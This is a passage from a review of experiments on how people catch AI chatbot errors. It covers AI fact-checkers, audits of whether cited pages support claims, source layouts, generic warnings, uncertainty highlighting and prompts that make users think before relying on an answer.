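The evidence for catching errors is weaker than that conclusion implies. When the experiment's chatbot was right, opening one standard deviation more AI pages multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.7 (*p* = .019). When it was wrong, the multiplier was 1.1 (*p* = .329), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 1.4. The clearest benefit was to people the chatbot had already given a right answer, perhaps because a second AI reassured them. But the difference between the two results could be chance, so the experiment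 doesn't rule out a useful effect on wrong answers.

The benefit also seems to depend more on who is checking than on the checking itself. Participants who generally consulted more AI tools were more accurate (*p* < .001), but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual (*p* = .978). People who use several assistants may already be better at choosing between answers. Alternatively, as with web searches, hard questions may prompt more checking, which would hide a real benefit.

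The browser logs recorded visits but not the answers people saw, so we can't tell how often a second AI repeated the mistake. The researchers had chosen questions that confuse both chatbots and search summaries, but some of the mistakes differed. On the question about forest area per person, the experiment's chatbot answered French Guiana, while AI search summaries tended to mention Canada or Russia. Both answers were wrong, but someone who saw both would have had a reason to keep looking.

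### When an AI acts as the fact-checker

Other experiments gave people an AI's verdict on a claim and measured whether this helped them judge the claim. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, summarised in *The Decision to Verify*, people checked claims either with ChatGPT's help or by reading passages from Wikipedia. Those with ChatGPT were faster and, on average, about equally accurate. But ChatGPT's wrong explanations lowered their accuracy, because a convincing wrong explanation leads readers towards the error.

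DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by humans. ChatGPT called 90% of the false headlines false. Of the true headlines, it called 15% true and 20% false, and expressed uncertainty about the rest.

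The AI fact-checks didn't improve discernment. People who had to see them scored 4.5 percentage points lower than people who saw only the headlines, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines.

The harm came when ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, which lowered belief in it by about 13 points, and when it was unsure about a false headline, which raised belief in it by about nine points. The model tested could confirm few true stories, so these results are weak evidence of how people would respond to today's more accurate assistants. They do show that a checker's accuracy on false claims alone is a poor guide to whether it will help.

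In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) built a more capable system of the same name, an AI fact-checker that searches the web, looks up existing fact-checks and presents information about each source. They tested it in an experiment with 961 American adults, who judged real-world claims about politics, health and international affairs. One group saw Althea's suggested verdict and the evidence for it. A second worked through the evidence with Althea, choosing what to examine and making provisional judgements. A third searched without Althea, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, the participants who returned judged claims without any tools.

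| Group | Accuracy straight after the task | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided use of Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Althea helped people a great deal while they were using it. Those who worked through the evidence were about as accurate at the time as those who read a ready-made verdict. Ten days later, neither group did better on new claims than people who had read unrelated news.

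The lead over people's own searches is less certain. The researchers recruited the own-search group later instead of assigning people to all four groups at random. They told this group to use any websites or tools, which could include chatbots, and didn't record what people used. Only 46% of the group returned after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% of the others, so its high final score may partly reflect who came back. Its members had also practised without Althea, and the final test was done without it too.

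The claims also favoured Althea, because professional fact-checkers had already ruled on nearly all of them, and the ready-made verdict came with the fact-checker's classification. The 84% therefore measures how well people judge a known rumour when an AI finds existing work on it. An AI would probably find no fact-check on the tenant's deadline.

### Whether searching the web changes the picture

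Unlike repetition, a search gives an AI check evidence from outside the model. In Tran's tests, a retrieved sentence that contained the correct answer fixed 67% to 76% of the persistent errors. Sentences without the answer fixed at most 16% and changed as many as 70% of right answers to wrong ones. A search that finds only loosely related text can therefore do harm.

AI tools that search the web can still disagree about the same claim. Churina and colleagues tested several tools on ten of their claims. Perplexity, an AI search engine, accepted one viral hoax as true, while Althea, ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode refuted it. A Perplexity user who asked any of those three would have seen the conflict. But every tool gave a simple true-or-false verdict on two partly true claims, so comparing their answers would not have shown that those claims were only partly true.

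Althea had the same weakness on a larger set of claims that fact-checkers had already judged. It scored 0.80 for claims the evidence refuted but only 0.23 for claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. An AI check is therefore least dependable when sources conflict, and a quick web search also does badly in those cases.

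Even an AI that checks answers against authoritative documents makes new mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that compared medical answers with official guidelines and rewrote any claim it judged unsupported. In an audit of 160 flagged cases, 59 claims were real fabrications, and the system fully corrected 38 of them. But in 15 other cases it replaced a correct claim with an error. When an assistant retracts a claim after a search, users should therefore read the passage that prompted the change before accepting the retraction.

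Two assistants that search the web are more independent if they read different pages. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found large differences in the sources they cited. Grok 4 included a BBC link in 28.5% of its responses, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5 and none for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers think this reflects whether companies comply with the BBC's restrictions on AI as much as how well their chatbots search. The audit doesn't show that different sources led to fewer shared errors, but users can compare the links to see whether two assistants cite different sources. If both assistants give the tenant 60 days and link to the same outdated guide, the tenant still has only one source.

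## Experiments on showing users the sources

An assistant that searches the web usually puts links beside its answer, so checking a source takes less effort than starting a new search. But the links may reassure people who never open them. Showing sources therefore helps only if the linked pages can expose errors and enough people look at them.

### How often a cited page supports the claim

Researchers audit citations by splitting AI answers into single claims and comparing each one with the text of the cited page. Because there are thousands of claims, an AI model usually makes the comparisons, and people recheck a sample of the results.

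Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches on Google in March and April 2026 and extracted 98,020 claims from the 7,583 AI summaries that appeared. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, disagreed with one another about 1.4% and did not mention 7.0%. For example, one summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the mission would only loop around it. The average summary made 13 claims, of which 1.4 lacked support, and about one claim was contradicted for every three summaries.

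When people rechecked 100 of the AI's verdicts, they agreed with 98. The 7.0% may still be too high, because the researchers didn't read cited pages on social media, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone made up 13% of the citations. But the audit was lenient in passing a claim if any of the cited pages supported it. A typical summary cited eight pages, so someone who opens just one link is less likely to find the claim there.

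*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the link directly after each claim supported it. The study covered ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using conversations donated by 613 people and tests of newer models. The adjacent link supported roughly 30% to 46% of claims, although the paper does not make clear whether that is a share of all claims or only of those with some support. Many other claims matched a different link in the same answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims matched a page that the assistant had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% matched nothing the assistant had found.

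If the tenant opens the link and the page doesn't mention the 60-day limit, the assistant may have attached the wrong link rather than invented the limit. Missing support is still a warning sign. When an AI grader scored the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's claims out of 5, claims supported by the adjacent link averaged 3.47, while those supported by none of the retrieved pages averaged 2.84.

Citations in long research reports seem to be less reliable. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on questions that required many sources. For models from the leading companies, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But how often the page supported the specific claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Glancing at the page is therefore a poor check, because the page is usually on the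 right topic even when it doesn't support the claim.

More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on searches and other tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the method treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every unlinked sentence before it, though the model may not have used the link that way, and counted uncertain cases as failures.

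The topic may also matter. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open models on unsolved biomedical questions and examined 4,649 citations of real papers. The next table compares its results with those of the other audits.

| Audit | What the researchers compared | Claims or citations with support |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claims in Google's AI summaries with all the cited pages | 89% |
| Amani and colleagues | Claims in chatbot answers with the adjacent link | 30% to 46% |
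| Onweller and colleagues | Claims in research reports by leading models with each cited page | 39% to 77% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Biomedical claims with the cited paper | 37% fully, 47% partly |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, because the audits used different questions and different standards of support. They do show that citations often have errors users could find by checking the sources. In the biomedical audit, one AI judge classed 15.9% of the citations as the wrong paper, and another judge classed 10.6% that way.

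*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage, so a link is not evidence that the model drew the sentence from that page. A reputable website doesn't guarantee an accurate summary either, since Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources and the accuracy of the summaries were largely unrelated.

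### Full text, passages or an explanation

The form of the evidence affects how many errors people catch once they decide to look at it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. Each article came with five facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, and 30% of the facts were wrong. The researchers had an AI invent plausible wrong answers, such as Alberta in place of Scotland.

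Each participant could open one kind of evidence. One group got the full article. For another, an ordinary search algorithm picked out the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. The last group got an AI's explanation of the answer and couldn't see the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
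| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted (70% were right) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught* | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected* | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Discernment* | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

*Calculated from accuracy and acceptance

The groups' overall accuracy was similar, and the differences could be due to chance (*p* = .08), but the groups differed greatly in how many errors they caught. Let *h* be the share of right answers that a group accepts and *m* the share of wrong answers it accepts. Acceptance is then 0.7*h* + 0.3*m*, and accuracy is 0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *m*), so acceptance minus accuracy is 0.3(2*m* − 1). For the explanation group this difference is 0.057, which makes *m* about 0.60. That group therefore accepted about three in five wrong answers, while the group with passages accepted only one in five.

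People who saw the passages could tell correct answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw the full article, and they took 13 seconds less per answer. People who read the AI explanations were faster still, mainly because they accepted nearly everything. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups and trusted the AI that produced the answers more. If only 5% of answers had been wrong, the explanation group would have had the highest accuracy, about 95%, even though it would still have missed most of the errors.

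The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage, though. The researchers told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The AI sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those objections. An honest AI checker would presumably mislead people less often. The result applies most directly to asking an assistant to support what it has already said, because that also prompts it to justify its answer.

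When the answer was simple, such as a place or a technology, all three groups were about equally accurate. For more complex answers, such as a list of threats to an animal or a summary of a study's main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also more accurate than those with passages, but that difference could be chance (*p* = .08). People with passages rejected more of the complex answers, perhaps because three paragraphs often confirmed only part of a list. The researchers decided to compare simple and complex answers after seeing their main results, so the comparison needs repeating.

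A passage would be enough for the tenant to check the number of days, but it might not include the rule about the forwarding address, which could be in another paragraph. When an answer has several parts or conditions, the user should go on from the passage to read the page.

Irons and colleagues excluded people who didn't open the evidence often enough, so their results show how well each form works when people use it, but not how many people would choose to use it.

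### When people are free to ignore the links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In 11 cases, a participant gave the right answer although ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those the participant had checked sources. For one question, participants had to work out how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong, and one participant discovered this only by looking at the sources. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

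The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, publishing their analysis plan in advance. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

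| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 | 58 s |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 | 64 s |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 | 79 s |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 | 82 s |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers from Theta. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a useful check should. Discernment was negative without links because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

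Real assistants usually give an explanation and links together. That combination gave the best results when Theta was right, but people accepted its wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither. The links seem to have offset the harm that explanations did, with little benefit beyond that. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the effects differ because links make checking easier, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate.

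Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. People opened a link for 26% of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open them. People spent about a minute longer on questions where they opened a link.

Even after opening a link, people accepted almost two-thirds of the wrong answers. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, but the researchers had obtained them by asking the AI search engine Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, so the pages may not have addressed the error directly. Some questions also required combining facts. To learn whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, a reader had to find two population figures and compare them.

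On that question, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones, so most people missed the contradictions or weren't put off by them. Because the researchers had not planted the contradictions, the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, looking for contradictions takes little effort, since the user only has to compare the answer's first sentence with the details that follow.

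### Why links can raise trust without improving judgement

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found a less encouraging effect in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4 and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that a web search had found for that answer. Others saw unrelated citations, which the researchers took at random from earlier participants' questions.

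Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the first citation produced most of the gain. In an analysis that adjusted for people's backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, which put them only about 0.13 points above no citation. The paper concludes that even random citations increase trust, but the ratings varied so much that a 0.13-point gap could easily be chance. Relevant citations clearly raised trust more than random ones did.

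Participants checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them. The researchers counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. People who checked gave lower trust ratings, probably in part because they already had doubts. When they checked a random citation, they trusted that answer about as much as answers without citations. But their ratings of later answers didn't fall, so finding one irrelevant source didn't make them more suspicious of the chatbot.

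These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. Ding and colleagues asked how much people trusted an answer but did not record whether it was true, while Kim and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also asked about confidence and found much the same effect as Ding and colleagues. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though fewer people accepted the wrong answer.

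The tasks differed too. Kim's participants had to work out the right answer, and the links were the only outside evidence they could use. Ding's participants only had to give a rating, so they had little reason to investigate. The links were also relevant in Kim's experiment but partly random in Ding's.

The overall effect of showing links depends on how many people open them. Suppose users open a link for a share *o* of wrong answers, and that this lowers their acceptance of those answers by *r*. Suppose also that the mere presence of links raises acceptance by *t* when users don't open them. Links then reduce overreliance only if

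*o* · *r* > (1 − *o*) · *t*

In Kim's experiment, people opened links for 25% of the wrong answers, and when they did, they rejected the answer 17.5 percentage points more often than people who had no links. At that rate, links would reduce overreliance as long as *t* was below 5.8 points. If people opened links for only 10% of answers, close to the rate at which Ding's participants looked at an address, the limit would fall to 1.9 points. The true limits are probably lower, because people who open links might have doubted the answer anyway.

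Kim's experiment showed no sign of *t*, the harm from links falsely reassuring people who don't open them. People who left the links closed accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 80% when there were no links. But this comparison isn't randomized either, and every link in the experiment was real and relevant. In everyday use, people open links very rarely and many of the cited pages don't support the claim, so there is less benefit to outweigh any false reassurance.

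### Where the sources appear on the screen

If opening a link is the obstacle, a different layout might help. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four layouts with 372 people, who used an AI search assistant to write a short essay on a policy question such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. All four layouts put numbered markers in the text, and users could click on a marker or a source card to read the source. The cards, which showed each source's title, website and a snippet of text, appeared in different places:

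- In the collapsible layout, a button above the answer revealed the list of cards.
- In the hover layout, a card popped up when the user pointed at a marker.
- In the footer layout, all the cards stood below the answer.
- In the sidebar layout, each card stood next to the sentence that cited it.

| Average per person | Collapsible | Hover | Footer | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times they opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
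| Total time reading sources | 69 s | 23 s | 41 s | 52 s |
| Times they pointed at a marker | 18 | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| Times they pointed at a card | 5 | 6 | 26 | 33 |
| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

People opened the most sources when the layout hid the details, but this doesn't make hiding them a good way to encourage checking. With the cards hidden, clicking a marker was a direct way to find out what a source was. People with other layouts could read the title and snippet first, and may have clicked less because they had already seen enough. Hovering over a card is weak evidence of reading it, though, since the mouse may have just been passing over it.

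People read very little of what they cited in any of the layouts, even though the task required them to cite evidence. They had to use at least four different sources, but those with hover cards opened a source only 1.2 times on average, so they must have cited most of their sources without opening them. Even the collapsible group spent little more than a minute reading sources in a session that typically lasted 23 minutes.

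The layout affected when people looked at sources. With the sidebar, 52% of actions after a spell of writing were returns to the sources, compared with 32% in the collapsible layout. People with hover cards more often inserted a citation and kept writing. People in the footer group added fewer citations after the fourth message, perhaps because the earlier lists had scrolled out of view.

An AI grader also scored the essays for critical thinking. The sidebar group did relatively better as the assistant supplied more citations. On combining several sources, for example, the sidebar group's estimated score was lower than the collapsible group's at first but higher after about 22 citations, slightly fewer than the average participant saw. But the number of citations depended partly on how much people asked, so more diligent people may have seen more sources and written better essays. He and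 Liu didn't plant any errors in the answers, so their experiment can't show which layout helps users catch the most fabrications. The layouts had no significant effect on trust, which suggests that making sources more visible doesn't make the assistant seem more credible.

### A display that makes checking cheap

These experiments support showing the relevant passage next to the claim, with a link to its place on the page. People checked claims faster with passages than with the full text, with no loss of discernment, and the sidebar led people to return to their sources while they wrote. Showing the passage also means people don't have to open the link, a step most of them skip. No experiment has yet tested this combination with people who are free to ignore it and answers that are sometimes wrong.

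The passage shown to users has to be copied from the source page. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a search algorithm copied whole paragraphs from the article, so it couldn't invent any wording. A summary or quotation that the assistant writes can contain fabrications, and an explanation of why the source supports the answer risks the overreliance that both Irons and Kim found.

Some links in Google's AI summaries include the wording of a passage, which lets a browser jump to it. With other assistants, users can get much the same result by asking for the exact sentence that supports a claim, opening the link and searching the page for a few words from that sentence.

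## Experiments on warnings, uncertainty marks and prompts to think

A passage beside a claim makes checking quicker, but only for people who have a reason to look at it. Designers have tried to give them that reason by attaching a warning to the answer, marking its doubtful parts, or making people think before they can use it. Several of these designs make people more cautious, but it has proved much harder to make them more cautious about wrong answers than about right ones.

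### Standing warnings

ChatGPT shows its users the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Such a warning costs the company almost nothing and takes a second to read, but it is the same for every answer, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2, one answer in 17 contained a major error. At that rate, the warning appears beside 16 answers without a major error for every answer with one, and people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

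The best evidence for warnings comes from Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, an experiment that preceded the group's study of web search. Each of the 419 participants saw 18 answers to general-knowledge questions, written by GPT-3.5, then a model behind ChatGPT. Six answers were genuine, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a glaring one. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

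| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5), genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average accuracy rating, minor fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average accuracy rating, major fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Minor fabrications recognised as inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Major fabrications recognised as inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

The warning reduced overreliance by making people doubt fabrications, with no sign that it made them doubt genuine answers. But the effect was small. Even with the warning, people recognised fewer than a third of the minor fabrications, and they were just as willing to like or share fabricated answers. The warning widened the gap in ratings between genuine and fabricated answers by 0.18 points for minor fabrications and 0.29 for major ones. In the group's later experiment, people's own web searches widened those gaps by 0.42 and 0.56, about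 twice as much, although the two experiments are not strictly comparable.

The set-up also favoured the warning. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so the warning was justified far more often than it would be in everyday use, and participants had little to do except judge the answers.

A similar warning made no detectable difference when people had to make a decision. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases that each had two plausible diagnoses. After a student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students switched 15.9% of the time when the message carried ChatGPT's usual warning and 15.3% without it. They gave the advice only about half the weight people typically give an adviser in such experiments, which left little room for a warning to reduce it.

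That trial is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect on the odds of switching runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so a useful effect in either direction remains possible. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so a student who followed ChatGPT was not making a mistake, and the trial measured neither overreliance nor underreliance.

A more prominent warning may not help either. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short passages of advice that carried no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner. Placement made no significant difference to how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. This measure is doubtful, however, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.1 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer. The participants' comments, which are more informative, show that some people trusted the AI more because they took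 the disclaimer as a sign that it was honest or aware of its limits.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues they reviewed. Specific warnings look more promising. In research by Cabrera and colleagues, which the review cites, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A note that the assistant often gets local deadlines wrong would give the tenant a specific claim to check, unlike a reminder that it can be wrong about anything.

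### Marking the doubtful words

An uncertainty mark tries to flag the doubtful parts of each answer automatically. The interface can, for example, colour the words to which the model gave a low probability. This takes little extra computation, but the probability depends on the wording as well as the fact. If "landlord" and "owner" are about equally likely, the interface may colour a harmless word. A wrong 60-day limit that many websites have copied may get a high probability and stay unmarked.

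Other systems score how likely each claim is to be true, for example by comparing several answers or looking for support in outside sources, and then colour whole phrases. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues found that people preferred and trusted a version that coloured every phrase according to its score. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of displaying such scores raised people's trust in the model. People who had at first thought the answer accurate then trusted it less, while people who had doubted it trusted it more. These shifts may reflect better judgement, but people who give a high or low first rating tend to give a more moderate second one anyway. Trust ratings also don't measure how many errors people caught.

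Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, came closer to measuring that. They asked 148 employees of their own company to read four AI-written biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were false. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could check the person's Wikipedia page. Each of five groups saw the false passages treated differently.

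| Treatment of false passages | Correct judgements | Opened the Wikipedia page | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 58% | 3.2 |
| Highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% | 3.2 |
| Plain, with true passages in blue | 78% | 60% | 3.3 |
| Removed, with a mark to show the gap | 86% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Replaced with vague wording | 90% | 56% | 3.9 |

Highlighting the false passages didn't help, even though human annotators had labelled every fact to make the highlights as accurate as possible. People who saw the highlights made fewer correct judgements than people who saw no marks, though the difference was not significant. They also opened Wikipedia less often than any other group. This could also be chance (*p* = .20), but it would be expected if some people treated the highlights as a substitute for checking. Do and Geyer mention an earlier study in which participants were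 confused that an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out.

Removing the false passages or making them vague led to significantly more correct judgements than highlighting them. People who read the vague versions accepted fewer false statements than people who saw orange highlights, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected true ones. Readers of the vague versions also trusted the AI more and found the answers about as complete and coherent as the others did.

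Part of this success came from the test's design, because the biographies shown to these two groups no longer contained the false statements that could mislead people. An assistant would also have to find the false passages without human annotators. In the medical system described earlier, only 59 of 160 flagged claims were real fabrications. If that system hid every claim it flagged, it would remove 101 sound claims along with the 59 false ones, and users could not check any of them.

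*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of doubt in an AI search engine's answers to medical questions. According to Do and Geyer's summary, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance and made people's own answers more accurate, but there was little evidence that they led people to consult more sources. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an experiment with 68 people, signs of certainty in an AI's displayed reasoning made people trust it more and feel surer of their decisions. Hedges are therefore useful only if the assistant hedges more often when it is wrong, and it is unlikely to hedge a fabrication that the model produces with high probability.

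### Ranking what to check

Even accurate marks leave readers of a long answer with more doubtful sentences than they have time to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, built a system that sorts them. U-Lens works in three steps:

1. It divides an answer into possible targets for checking, which can be a word, a sentence, a passage, or a relation between two statements that may not fit together.
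2. It estimates the probability *P* that each word, sentence or passage has factual support, using signals from the model's text generation, and gives the target a priority of 1 − *P*. For relations, it uses a separate confidence score.
3. It lists the targets in order of priority. Each one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search.

Mei and colleagues trained the estimates on 7,059 pieces of AI-written text, which another AI model with web search had labelled as supported or not.

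Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 then checked two long AI answers each, as if preparing them for a teammate. They could check only five items per answer. They used U-Lens for one answer and, for the other, an interface that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, based on the same estimates.

| Average per answer | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
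| Time per check | 3.5 min | 2.7 min |
| Checks spent on text without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts on the items checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 2.6 |

U-Lens saved time and almost eliminated wasted checks, but it did not make people significantly better at judging whether the item they checked was right.

Thirteen participants said the system drew their attention to details they would have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. But six worried that it fragmented their reading or led them to overlook unmarked text. One said of errors in unmarked sentences, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues did not count the errors left in the finished answers or test whether people rejected sound claims, so the system's effects on overreliance and underreliance are unknown.

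The test answers also suited U-Lens unusually well, because the researchers had excluded any that were nearly flawless, leaving plenty of errors to rank. In an everyday answer with one fabrication or none, most of a ranked list would be false alarms. U-Lens also needs signals from inside the model, and the researchers ran it on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, so ordinary users can't simply add it to the assistant they already have.

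### Making people think first

Forced thinking is meant to stop people from accepting AI answers out of habit. An interface can require people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, make them wait, or hide the AI's suggestion until they ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested such designs, which it called cognitive forcing functions, with people making decisions about nutrition. The designs reduced overreliance significantly more than simply explaining the AI's suggestions did.

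The designs were also unpopular. People tended to prefer and trust the systems with which they performed worse. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so they did less for those who probably needed the most encouragement.

That study predates ChatGPT. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a newer form of forced thinking with a warning and with uncertainty marks. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose beans or sweets they had to count by eye. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from the model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for wrong advice on the logic questions to be as common as right advice. One group saw the advice as it was, and the others saw it in one of these forms:

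- With a disclaimer, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.
- With highlighting, words to which the model had given a probability below about 61% appeared in pink, and those below about 37% in red.
- With an implied answer, the advice argued for an option without naming it, or left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to work out what it recommended.

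The next table gives the results for the logic questions. It covers only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, because people whose answer matched the advice did not have to choose whom to believe.

| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% | 0.10 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.27 |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 0.14 |
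| Implied answer | 37% | 42% | 0.21 |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance. People in those groups also seemed to reject more of the right advice, although that change was not significant. Their overall ability to tell right advice from wrong did not clearly improve. This could lead to worse decisions overall when an assistant is usually right. If the advice were wrong in only one in 20 of these disagreements, the same rates would give 65% correct decisions with plain advice and 53% with highlighting.

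Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice (*p* = .04), which is surprising after the trial with medical students. But Bo and colleagues compared this balance with the plain-advice group 12 times, counting three ways of scoring the jar estimates, and found no other significant result. One result this strong among 12 comparisons could easily be chance.

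In the jar task, no design improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and following good advice. Implied answers reduced overreliance the most, but they also led people to ignore more good advice. When the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as following it, the share of bad advice that people followed fell from 85% to 57%, while the share of good advice they ignored rose from 9% to 33%. Some people apparently decided it wasn't worth finishing the sum.

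The disclaimer added little time. Highlighting took people significantly longer, and in the jar task implied answers nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. All three designs made people rate the advice as less helpful. Highlighting also made it seem less accurate and left people less confident. On the logic questions, people's confidence generally rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

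Everyone in the experiment, including the group given plain advice, had to answer before seeing the advice. That requirement forced them to think, so the differences between groups show only what each design adds for people who have already thought about the question. The designs might have a stronger effect on people who go straight to an assistant.

The researchers also avoided questions of fact, because a person who doesn't know a fact can't work it out by reasoning. Most AI fabrications concern such facts. Thinking harder could help a user notice that an answer contradicts itself, but it won't reveal whether the tenant's city allows 30 days or 60. A prompt to think can help with that only if it leads the user to a source.

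### When a coach takes the place of the search

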